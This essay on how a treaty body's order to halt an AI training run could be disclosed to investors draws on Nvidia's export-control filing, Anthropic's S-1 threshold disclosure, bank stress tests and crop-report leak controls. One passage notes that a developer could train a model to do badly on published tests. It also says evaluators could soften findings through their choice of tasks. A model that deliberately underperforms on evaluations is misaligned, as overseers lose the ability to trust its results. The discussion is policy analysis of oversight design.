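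Fortune (2025) reported that the shares lost almost 7% in after-hours trading. They closed 6.9% down the next day, when the S&P 500 also fell 2.2%. The after-hours drop is better evidence of the filing's effect because it came before most of the next day's other news. Nvidia was then worth about $2.7 trillion, so its market value fell by roughly $190 billion, about 35 times the $5.5 billion charge the company expected. The charge covered unsold stock and purchase commitments, while investors also had to allow for years of lost sales. Nvidia later put the charge at $4.5 billion and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter. In July, about three months into a licence requirement that was meant to last indefinitely, the company said the government had assured it of licences.

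Nvidia's filing also revealed news that affected its competitor AMD, whose MI308 chip fell under the same controls. AMD announced possible charges of up to $800 million the next day. Nvidia, a supplier, had disclosed the government's decision before the Commerce Department publicly confirmed it, and nobody seems to have considered this improper. A halt order could reach the public the same way unless the companies were forbidden to disclose it.

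### How Anthropic disclosed its threshold

In November 2026 a developer told investors that it had met one of its own capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its earlier pace. For this second route, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

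"Twice" refers to results per year, which is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81. Meeting the threshold calls for measures such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, but it doesn't stop any training run.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the successive versions of Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

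| Date in 2026 | Document | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI had sped up its progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original S-1 | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reviews | Progress was about twice as fast as before, and the threshold might already have been met in July |
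| 9 November | Report on the model Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic did not consider that this model met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by future models and its overall rate of progress |

Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to benchmark scores for internal models, data on computing power, interviews, and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In return, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that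 redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

The public wording of the August report was defensible, but it did not show readers how close the call was. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

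Securities law probably had a lot to do with what appeared in November. The rule in *Macquarie* does not protect a company that is selling shares through a registration statement. Under a separate statute, investors can sue if that document omits a material fact it had to include, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Lawyers seem to have made the edits with that liability in mind. The first amendment changed a warning about what Anthropic might fail to notice into an admission that it had failed before. The second removed a sentence saying the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. That sentence may still have been literally true, since the determination rested on future models, but keeping it would have given investors the lesser fact without the more important determination.

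Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public got the news on 10 November at least partly because Anthropic was about to sell shares. If the company had reached the same view a year earlier, with no share sale planned, no American investor-protection rule would have required it to publish anything. If it had reached it the month after listing, it might have been able to wait for its annual report.

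The filing still gave investors a conclusion without most of the evidence, and it did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honestly held opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. This does not oblige a developer to publish its forecasts, and a company may keep trade secrets as long as what it does publish is not misleading without them. Anthropic was not yet listed, so there is no share price from which to measure what the news was worth. METR's main result had also been public for five days, through coverage such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), so the new information was mainly Anthropic's agreement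 that its own threshold had been met.

### The European duty to publish

European law, by contrast, requires issuers to publish inside information as soon as possible under Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation, as the law firm CMS explains. Unlike the trading ban, this duty covers only information that directly concerns the issuer, and it binds only issuers that sought or approved trading in their securities on an EU market. It therefore applies to ASML, which is listed in Amsterdam, but not to an American company whose shares trade on a German exchange without its involvement.

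An issuer could traditionally delay publication if three conditions held: prompt disclosure would harm its legitimate interests, the delay was unlikely to mislead the public, and it could keep the information confidential. If the regulation had applied to Nvidia in April 2025, the company would have had trouble meeting the second condition, because the press was reporting that the restriction had been dropped.

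Since 5 June 2026, issuers have not had to publish the intermediate steps of a "protracted process", such as a long negotiation, and the duty to disclose starts with the final event, according to Arthur Cox (2026). If the company can no longer keep the matter confidential, it must publish earlier. The European Commission has listed typical final events, but Jones Day (2026) notes that the list is not exhaustive and that issuers must be able to justify their own decisions to regulators. The second condition for delaying disclosure also changed. Chambers describes a test of whether the delayed information contradicts what the company has already told the public. A developer that had just announced that training was on schedule could not delay disclosing an order to stop.

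A listed developer that received a draft finding would now presumably say nothing until the decision arrived, provided that the body's procedure counts as a "protracted process", which the law does not define. Annunziata (2026), a professor of financial law, argues that the test should be whether the issuer takes part in the process rather than whether it controls it. A developer that answers questions and contests a draft takes part without having control, so on his view it could probably keep the draft confidential. If courts instead required control, each step might need its own disclosure decision, and drafts would reach the public much sooner.

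Even the final event is uncertain under the draft treaty, because a Council member could veto a pause already in force. The safer reading is that the pause order counts as the final event, because the run stops when the order arrives. If a member then vetoed the pause, the developer would have to publish the veto as well.

### Ordered to keep quiet

US SEC rules partly answer this question for national secrets by forbidding companies to include in their filings any information that a federal agency has classified under an executive order. If the US government received a finding in confidence from an international organisation, it could classify its copy. It would find it harder to classify what the developer knows from its own work, since classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The text of an order to stop ten thousand chips might therefore be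 secret even though the fact that they had stopped was company information.

A secrecy order from the body would not by itself have such status. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation does not automatically become law that American courts enforce. Congress would have to pass a statute, or the treaty would have to make clear that it applies directly. Until then, the developer could mostly rely on its right to stay silent, and its lawyers would cancel share sales and buybacks. Silence would work until the next quarterly report, or until an analyst asked on an earnings call whether training was going well. In *Basic*, the court treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence, but an executive who has answered that question every quarter would reveal something by declining to answer.

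Four existing arrangements deal with similar conflicts. The first is the SEC's rule on cyber incidents, which since December 2023 has required American companies to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can delay the report by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary cases a further 60 for national security alone. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July, twelve weeks after learning of the claim. A halt order is not a cyber incident, so the Attorney General could not delay disclosure of one unless the rules changed.

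American bank supervisors impose much broader secrecy. Their examination reports and ratings belong to the agency, and a bank may not publish them without the agency's permission, even if they are important to shareholders. Securities law still applies to the underlying facts, so a bank with poor risk controls may have to describe the problem without mentioning its supervisor's criticism. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, and investors learned the number only after the collapse. The law generally requires supervisors to publish formal enforcement orders, however.

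Under the banking approach, an AI developer could announce that it had paused a run but not that anyone had ordered it to. Investors knew that Anthropic's six-week delay in November was voluntary. Announcing a pause "to improve security" while under a secret halt order could be worse than saying nothing, because investors would assume that the developer could resume whenever it liked.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, has issued guidelines on this problem for European banks. Under these, a supervisor's decision on how much capital a bank must hold can be inside information. A bank may hold back a draft decision, since the supervisor could still change it. Supervisors also give banks non-binding capital guidance that they don't normally publish, but ESMA thinks even this may be inside information if it would force a bank to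 raise money or differs from what investors expect. Cleary Gottlieb describes a further revision of the guidelines to fit the 2026 rules.

Article 17 has a separate exception for threats to the financial system as a whole. A bank can delay disclosure in the public interest if the market regulator consents, and the regulator must reconsider at least once a week.

| Arrangement | Who permits secrecy | When it ends |
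|---|---|---|
| US cyber incidents | The Attorney General, in writing | After 30 to 120 days, unless the SEC grants more |
| US bank supervision | The supervisor, by default | No set date |
| EU draft capital decisions | The bank, if it meets the conditions for delay | When the decision is final or leaks |
| EU threats to financial stability | The market regulator | When the regulator withdraws consent or the news leaks |

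### What the treaty would have to say

The cyber rule has a deadline, and the European exception has frequent review and a release when news leaks. A halt treaty would need something of both. One possible clause:

> A company that receives a halt order shall keep it confidential until the body publishes it or the secrecy period ends, whichever comes first. The body shall notify the securities regulators concerned in writing. While the order is confidential, the company shall not be liable to anyone under any party's law for failing to disclose it, and shall not issue, buy or sell its own securities. If the order becomes publicly known, confidentiality ends and the company may confirm the order. The same terms apply to any company that must help carry out the order.

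The words "liable to anyone" matter because a promise by governments not to prosecute would leave shareholders free to sue. The ban on dealing in its own securities stops the developer from raising money on terms it knows are wrong, though this could be hard on a developer that needs cash every quarter. The last sentence covers the hyperscaler, which would otherwise be free, or perhaps obliged, to file a disclosure while the developer had to stay silent.

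The leak provision would probably decide most cases. Hundreds of researchers would know that their run had stopped, and under European law the developer would lose its permission to delay disclosure as soon as it could not keep that information confidential. A treaty that required silence after an accurate newspaper report would recreate the conflict that the clause is meant to remove. It would also prevent the developer from correcting an inaccurate report, such as one saying that all its training had stopped when the order covered a single run.

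If the company were exempt, anyone who bought its shares during the secrecy period would have paid too much and would have nobody to sue. This is a strong argument for keeping that period short, though its length depends on the body's timetable. Governments would also have to write the exemption into national law before the first order. In the EU, that would probably mean amending Article 17, since the public-interest exception covers only financial institutions.

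### Developers without listed shares

OpenAI has no public shareholders who could demand disclosure. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A finding between those dates would have gone into a draft that only the company, its advisers and the SEC could see. Anti-fraud law still applies to private share sales, so an unlisted developer must not mislead the investors it raises money from, but it can tell them about a finding under a confidentiality agreement.

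The public would then depend on the suppliers' disclosures. Anthropic's S-1 identified its suppliers. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) lists agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, out of more than $530 billion for computing power over eight to ten years. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the amended filing a week later put total commitments at $895.4 billion. An unlisted developer publishes no such list. American accounting rules require a supplier to report when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. In January 2026, Microsoft voluntarily told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted commercial revenue.

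A supplier that learned of a halt order against OpenAI would have no general duty under American law to disclose it. A duty would arise later and indirectly, when a contract ended, a customer missed a payment or the next quarterly report fell due. In Europe, the order would at first concern the supplier only indirectly, so its staff would be banned from trading but the company would not have to publish the information. Once OpenAI cancelled a purchase large enough to matter, the cancellation would concern the supplier directly, and the supplier would have to disclose it. If the treaty still required secrecy, the supplier would have to explain the lost sales without mentioning the halt, and investors would start guessing which customer had stopped buying and why.

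## What do bank stress tests show about publishing such findings?

American bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret, but every June the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, publishes estimates of how much each of the country's biggest banks would lose in a severe recession. Most of these banks are issuers, the estimates draw on confidential records, and a bad result can limit payouts to shareholders. Few other official findings are as similar to a finding about a training run, and economists have measured how investors respond to the Fed's estimates.

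### How the results reach the public

In a stress test, the supervisor sets out a hypothetical recession and estimates whether each bank would survive it. The Fed sets paths for 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, and uses 21 statistical models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. It then looks at the lowest level each bank's capital would reach. Capital is the shareholders' money, so it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

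Since 2020 the result has determined an individual requirement for each bank, the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest capital ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends,

where each term is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9.5% and plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3%. It must hold that on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%. A worse result means a larger buffer, which leaves less for dividends and share buybacks.

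Investors know in advance when stress test results will be released. On 9 June 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would release results for 32 banks on Wednesday 24 June at 4 p.m., when the New York Stock Exchange closes. In earlier notices, the Federal Reserve (2024, 2025) set the release for 4:30 p.m. All the banks' results come out together, and most investors have the night to read them. Some shares trade in the evening, so a late release slows the fastest traders but doesn't stop them.

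Banks learn some of this earlier. Until 2019, the Fed showed each bank its own result before publication so that the bank could reduce its planned payouts (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021, *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*). Only banks that would otherwise have fallen below a legal minimum reduced them. Under current rules, a bank has 15 days after receiving its preliminary buffer to ask the Fed to reconsider it. Advance notice lets a bank correct mistakes, but it also creates insiders at every bank in the test.

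### The 2009 test and its leaks

Supervisors ran the first coordinated American stress test in early 2009, a few months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when few investors trusted any bank's accounts. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) describes the test, which covered 19 companies with two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. Supervisors published their method on 24 April and the results on 7 May. Ten companies were short of capital, by about $75 billion in all. Those ten and several others raised $100 billion by issuing shares. The US Treasury had promised capital to qualifying banks that could not raise it from investors, and only Ally Financial needed it.

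*Should bank stress test results be public* (Hennessey, 2009) cites a Wall Street Journal report that supervisors gave the banks their results privately on 24 April, asked them not to disclose them, and planned to publish them ten days later. Hennessey, a former economic adviser to President George W. Bush, doubted that the results would stay secret that long. He favoured publication, which he thought carried a small risk of panic and a much larger chance of somewhat better-informed markets.

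He was right to doubt it. Publication slipped by three days, and the day before the release newspapers reported that Bank of America would need about $34 billion, close to the official figure of $33.9 billion. The bank's shares rose about 17% that day, because investors had feared something worse and knew that the government would provide the capital if nobody else did. Anyone who had learned of the shortfall early and bet against the bank would have lost money.

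In March 2012 the Fed planned to publish its stress test results on a Thursday. On the Tuesday afternoon, while the market was still open, JPMorgan Chase announced a higher dividend and a $15 billion share buyback, which showed that it had passed. investingLive reports that the Fed then decided to release all the results at 4:30 that day.

JPMorgan's shares rose 7%, and investors also bought shares in other banks, including Citigroup. That evening the Fed's release showed that Citigroup had fallen short, and its shares fell in late trading. Anyone at Citigroup who already knew the result could have sold to those buyers before the price fell. Like JPMorgan, a developer that learned early of a favorable finding would be tempted to announce it, and investors would then wonder about every rival that stayed silent.

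### What happened to prices

In early studies of stress tests, bank shares rose on average on some release dates and fell on others, and the average abnormal return was often close to zero. Flannery and colleagues saw that an average of zero can result from large moves that cancel out. If two banks gain 3% and two lose 3%, the average is the same as if nobody had reacted. Opposing moves are especially likely when investors know the date in advance, because each share price already reflects a guess about that bank, and the guess can be wrong in either direction.

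Flannery and colleagues therefore also measured the size of each abnormal return regardless of direction. They studied nine release dates between 2009 and 2015, with 17 to 23 tested banks on each, and added up abnormal returns from the trading day before the release to the day after. The total averaged a gain of 0.87%, but its average size, up or down, was 2.75%.

Because this measure ignores direction, its average is above zero even on ordinary days, so the researchers compared it with the same banks' usual three-day moves. The moves around the release were larger than usual on all nine dates, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Trading volume was also unusually high on all nine. Large banks outside the test moved by an average of 2.38%, and the effect was stronger for those whose shares usually moved in step with the tested banks'. A halt would probably move the shares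 of the developer's closest rivals too, and anyone who averaged the developer's loss with its rivals' gains might wrongly conclude that investors hadn't reacted.

Other researchers are more skeptical. Marcelo Fernandes, Deniz Igan and Marcelo Pinheiro also ignored direction but looked at a longer period around each release, and found no significant effect. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that a bank's results tend to resemble its results in earlier years, which would make them less newsworthy over time. Flannery and colleagues found no such decline, but their data end in 2015, and few banks had failed a test since 2009.

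Guerrieri and Modugno used a narrower window, comparing each share's closing price before the release with its opening price the next morning, which excludes most of the day's other news. They also used the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company fails to repay its debts. These prices rise when investors think default is more likely.

From 2013 to 2019 the Fed released stress test results in two stages about a week apart. The first stage had no direct consequences for the banks. In the second, the Fed could object to a bank's plan for paying its shareholders. This made it possible to separate news about a bank's strength from news about what the supervisor would do.

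| News | Share price overnight | Cost of insuring the bank's debt |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: lowest capital ratio 1 point higher than the year before | +0.22% | Falls by about 0.4 basis points |
| Second stage: the Fed objects to the payout plan or withholds approval | −2.1% | No clear change |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall of 0.4 basis points cuts the cost of insuring $10 million of debt by $400 a year. The effect is tiny, but it suggests investors learned something about the banks' safety even when no penalty was at stake. Shareholders cared far more about the Fed's objections. When the Fed objected to Citigroup's plan in 2014, Citigroup's shares fell overnight, and the fall was among the worst 1% of their overnight moves in the previous six months. In 2017 most bank shares had one of their best nights, but Capital One, which received a mild rebuke,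 had one of its worst.

A bank worth $150 billion that falls 2.1% overnight loses more than $3 billion in value. The Fed had only restricted payouts, and the bank could seek approval for them later. An order to halt a developer's main project would probably have a much larger effect on the developer's value.

Guerrieri and Modugno also looked for unusual moves on the nights before and after the first-stage releases and found far fewer of them. This is mildly reassuring about leaks, but an insider could have traded during the day, or in small amounts over a week, without visibly affecting overnight prices. Both economists worked for the Fed, and Hirtle and Kovner worked for its New York branch, so most of the best evidence comes from employees of the institution that runs the tests.

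### Whether to publish at all

Bank supervisors usually keep their findings secret, partly because bankers speak more freely to an examiner who will not repeat what they say. Goldstein and Sapra, professors of finance and accounting, weigh the arguments in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2013) and see two main benefits in disclosure. Investors who know which banks are weak will charge them more for funding, which gives managers a reason to take fewer risks. Publication also disciplines the supervisor, since outsiders can later compare its judgement with what happened.

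The first drawback they describe is that publishing results can stop banks from insuring one another. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will be short of $5 billion next month, but not which. They can agree to contribute $500 million each to cover the shortfall. If the supervisor names the bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to sign. In AI, a lender might finance several developers on similar terms because it can't tell whose run will be halted. After a finding is published, it could refuse to refinance the developer that most needed the money.

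Another danger is that managers will work to improve the published number instead of the bank. Investors may also overreact to public news, because each of them has to consider what the others will do. Even a depositor who thinks a bank is sound has reason to withdraw money if everyone else is about to panic. Publishing everything also gives analysts less reason to do their own research, so the supervisor learns less from share prices.

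Goldstein and Sapra still conclude that disclosure is beneficial because it makes the financial system more stable, even if it can make individual banks behave worse. Some of their worries have not come true so far. Flannery and colleagues found that tested banks attracted more analysts, whose forecasts did not become less accurate, and that the banks did not noticeably change their mix of loans or lend less to one another. But the study covered mostly calm years, and the theory is mainly about crises.

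For a halt trigger, the strongest argument for publication is probably that it disciplines the supervisor. Outsiders could hardly check the international body's judgements, but a record of published all-clears would show whether it had missed something. Market discipline could work in the wrong direction, because investors punish a weak bank but might reward a developer whose model was capable enough to be halted.

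### Did fear of markets soften the findings?

A bank supervisor who expects a bad stress test result to start a panic has a reason to produce a better result. Europe's first two published stress tests are the usual examples.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
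| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |

The 2010 test took place during a crisis over the debts of Greece and other euro countries. It assumed losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the larger amounts they meant to keep until repayment. Both big Irish banks in the test passed. Four months later, Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

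The July 2011 test was stricter, but it still did not assume that a European government would default. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank with large holdings of government bonds, passed easily, with a capital ratio of 10.4% after the hypothetical recession against a pass mark of 5%. In October, it could no longer borrow the short-term money it depended on. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

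The test measured capital, and Dexia ran out of cash, so its pass does not prove that anyone altered its result. Still, the choice of what to test was convenient for European governments, which were insisting that no euro country other than Greece would default. A supervisor who published a scenario with such a default would have contradicted them. In December 2011 the European Banking Authority, which had coordinated the July test, raised the required capital ratio to 9%, valued government bonds closer to their market prices, and told banks to find €115 billion. That was 46 times the July shortfall, and most of the difference came from the new rules rather than changes at the banks.

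Evaluators of an AI model could soften a finding in the same way without changing any data. They would choose the tasks, how hard to push for the model's best performance, and how much human help still counts as "without human help". Officials who feared a crash in chip shares could ask for a narrower set of tasks, and every published score would still be accurate.

The banks also applied pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported just after the 2009 release that in an earlier version, Citigroup's shortfall was about $35 billion and Bank of America's was more than $50 billion. The published figures were $5.5 billion and $33.9 billion. The banks had argued that supervisors underestimated their income and ignored asset sales already under way. Some of those objections were probably correct, and supervisors need to hear them. But outsiders could not tell which changes corrected errors and which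 were concessions.

One reply to the fear of panic is to publish more. In 2020 the Fed planned to withhold individual banks' results from an extra stress test on the Covid pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti warned in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would backfire, because disclosure is the main point of a supervisory test and anything short of full transparency risks instability. The Fed still published only totals and ranges, but it published each bank's results again in the next round that December.

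Europe's 2011 stress test partly supports that reply. Along with the results, the European authority published about 3,200 figures for each bank, including how much it had lent to each government. An investor who found the scenario too mild could assume a Greek or Italian default and calculate a harsher result. Flannery and colleagues cite research by Atif Ellahie which found that the release reduced the differences in what investors knew and helped them tell strong banks from weak ones, but increased uncertainty more generally.

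American investors calmed down in 2009, when they had both detailed test results and a promise of public money. *Runs versus Lemons* (Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon, 2017) uses a model to explain the connection. In the model, a government can risk a revealing test if it has the money to stop a bank run, and otherwise has a reason to keep the test vague. In 2011 several European governments could not afford to rescue their own banks.

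### Publishing the test as well as the result

American banks have also complained that they could not see how the Fed reached its results. In December 2024 their trade groups sued for more transparency and a say in the rules. The Fed's proposal of November 2025 would give them much of what they wanted. The Fed would publish its models' equations and coefficients every year, and ask for comments on each year's scenario and on any important change to a model. It would also give each bank nonpublic details of its own result, provided the other banks in the test got similar details about theirs.

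Goldstein and Sapra had recommended almost the opposite. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they advised keeping the models secret so that banks can't study for the test, and publishing detailed information about what each bank owns so that investors can see whether it cheated.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), Fed governor Michael Barr, who had been in charge of bank supervision there until early 2025, argued against the plan. He expected a "one-way ratchet" in which banks would object to every assumption that raised their requirements and ignore those that were too lenient, so the test would become easier each year. He also expected banks to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate. He calculated that changes to three groups of models would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised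 in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its income model to offset much of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. If disclosure turned out to be a mistake, the Fed could not undo it, because the banks would already know the models.

To prevent gaming, the proposal would base the test on the loans and investments that banks held on 30 September and publish the draft scenario by 15 October, too late for a bank to change those holdings. The disadvantage is that results published in June would describe a bank as it was nine months earlier, instead of six.

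An AI inspectorate could do much the same by taking a copy of the model before it published its tests, so that the developer couldn't train the model to do badly on those tasks. But a nine-month-old copy would be of little use in a field where the leading companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The inspectorate would need new tests almost as often as it took new copies.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that had been through public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from freezing them "at outdated levels". *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell less in the June test than in any other since the 2020 reform. The result did not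 change how much capital any bank had to hold. Barr had already warned that the proposed scenario was mild compared with earlier ones.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September, by a vote of 6–1 according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the final rules stay close to the proposal. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results, and it expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Barr cast the vote against. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had made a similar objection to averaging in 2025, saying "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

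It is too early to know whether Barr's ratchet will appear. If it does, an AI inspectorate that invited comments on its tests should expect something similar, because developers would have the data and money to contest every task that made a model look dangerous. They would face more organised opposition than banks do, since many safety researchers would object to tests that were too easy, but those researchers would seldom have seen the model.

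### Where the comparison fails

The Fed can schedule its stress test results for a Wednesday in June because the recession it tests is hypothetical. A training run could meet a halt trigger in any week, and waiting for the next release date would mean either letting the run continue or stopping it in secret. Unscheduled findings would also surprise investors more, because they have weeks to estimate how each bank will do before the Fed publishes stress test results. The stress test evidence is therefore a better guide to publishing regular all-clears than to announcing a sudden halt.

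Testing many banks at once also protects each of them. When 32 results come out together, investors compare them, and a mediocre bank attracts little attention. In 2020 the Fed could publish a range of results without identifying individual banks because there were more than thirty of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an announcement that "one developer" had met a trigger would lead analysts to guess which one from clues such as a recently cancelled conference talk. They might guess wrong, and that company's shareholders would then lose money over a finding about another company.

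Since 2020, a bank whose capital falls a little further in a stress test has had to hold a little more capital. With a halt trigger, a small difference in score can determine whether a developer may continue or must stop. Early knowledge of a close result is therefore more valuable, and the developer has a strong reason to contest the last few points of the score.

In other respects Europe is the better model, because its tests depended on many governments. National supervisors tested their own countries' banks, and the European authority checked and published the results. Two days before the 2011 release, Helaba, a German public-sector bank, refused to let the authority publish its full results, because the two disagreed about what counted as capital. The public then knew roughly what the results would have shown. The Fed can publish without anyone's consent, but a treaty body might need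 the consent of the developer's home state, and investors could learn of a bad finding from a dispute over releasing it.

The comparison is weakest on money, because raising capital can fix a bank's shortfall but can't restart a developer's halted training run. Suppose a bank worth $50 billion is $10 billion short of capital. If it sells $10 billion of new shares at a fair price, it is then worth $60 billion, and the old shareholders' five-sixths is still worth $50 billion. In practice, new investors want a discount and some of the benefit goes to the bank's lenders, but the sale still fixes the shortfall. Now suppose a halt order reduces a developer's value from $50 billion to $35 billion. If the developer sells $15 billion of new shares, it is worth $50 billion again, but the old shareholders own only 70% of it, so their stake is still worth $35 billion.

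Governments could still limit the damage by lending to the smaller cloud companies that had built data centres for the halted developer, or by guaranteeing the developer's debts during the halt, so that a finding did not lead to a wave of defaults. The body would then find it easier to publish a bad result, much as American supervisors did in 2009 when they had the Treasury's backing. But the governments would have to agree on the funding before the first finding, and lenders who knew they were protected would be willing to finance larger training runs.

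## How do other bodies keep market-moving findings from leaking, and does it work?

For more than a century, governments have tried to keep crop forecasts, economic statistics and drug decisions secret until their release, with mixed results. The best evidence supports the simplest measure, which is to stop showing results early to officials who have no decision to make about them. Most other controls help investigators find a leaker afterwards, and it is hard to tell how many leaks they prevent.

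### The window blind

In the early 1900s, three officials at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) settled the government's cotton estimates. *Safeguarding America's Agricultural Statistics* (Allen, 2007) describes how one of them, E.S. Holmes, would then leave the building and give the figure to Louis Van Riper, a New York cotton trader. When rumours spread, the head of the bureau ordered all three to stay inside until publication. Holmes began signalling with a window blind instead. He and Van Riper had agreed on a likely figure, and Holmes set the blind at the middle of the window if the estimate was close to it, and higher or lower if it wasn't.

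On 2 June 1905, after Holmes had sent his signal, a colleague asked for a second look and the officials changed the figures. Van Riper had already traded on the old ones, and he complained by telegram that the published report was fraudulent, which showed he had known the figures in advance. There was no law against insider trading then, and Holmes eventually paid a $5,000 fine.

The department replaced the three officials with a board whose members rotated, and it sealed the room properly. Staff disconnected the telephones and watched the windows. Field agents' reports stayed in a mailbox with two locks until the doors were shut, so nobody could work out the national total while they could still leak it.

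The department's National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) still locks its staff in. NASS's *Security Pledge* describes an armed guard, sealed window shades, a ban on phone calls and email, and equipment that detects electronic signals. In 2017 NASS said publicly that it had not had a data breach since before the board began in 1905. That record is impressive, but it includes only breaches that somebody noticed. Holmes might have carried on for years if his partner had kept quiet. Corn and soybean futures also tend to move in the right direction shortly before some USDA reports, which could be the result of leaks or of good private research.

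A locked room suits a figure that takes a day to compile, but evaluators might work on a draft finding for weeks, and the developer would know much of the evidence anyway. It could still help to have separate teams test separate capabilities, with nobody combining their scores until the day of the decision. This would fail if one test mattered much more than the rest.

Until 2018, journalists could also read the crop reports about 90 minutes early, under an embargo, according to USDA (2018). News companies had servers close to the department, which could give their customers an advantage for about two seconds after each release, according to Virginia Tech. DTN's *USDA Ends Report Access for Media* (2018) reports that farm groups and smaller users of the data had complained about the volume of trading in those seconds. The advantage had become valuable partly because the Chicago exchange stopped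 halting trading around the reports in 2012. Adjemian and Irwin (2018), in *USDA Announcement Effects in Real-Time*, found that prices then became noticeably more volatile at each release, though only for a few minutes.

The department ended the journalists' early access that August. Adjemian and Irwin later found no evidence of extra volatility at release times, so the change seems to have done the market little harm.

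### Prices that move before the news

If prices regularly move in the right direction just before an announcement, somebody may have seen it early. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) looks for this drift around 30 U.S. economic announcements between January 2008 and March 2014, using futures on the S&P 500 and ten-year government bonds. Twenty of the announcements moved prices. For nine of those, prices began to drift about half an hour before the release, and the drift made up roughly 40% of the total move. The paper estimates that early traders made $95 million in stock futures and $89 million in bond futures.

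They also surveyed the publishers about their release procedures. The counts below cover the twenty announcements that moved prices.

| How journalists received the figures | Announcements | With early drift |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as everyone else | 4 | 2 |
| In a news lock-up | 13 | 5 |
| Electronically, on a promise not to share them | 3 | 2 |

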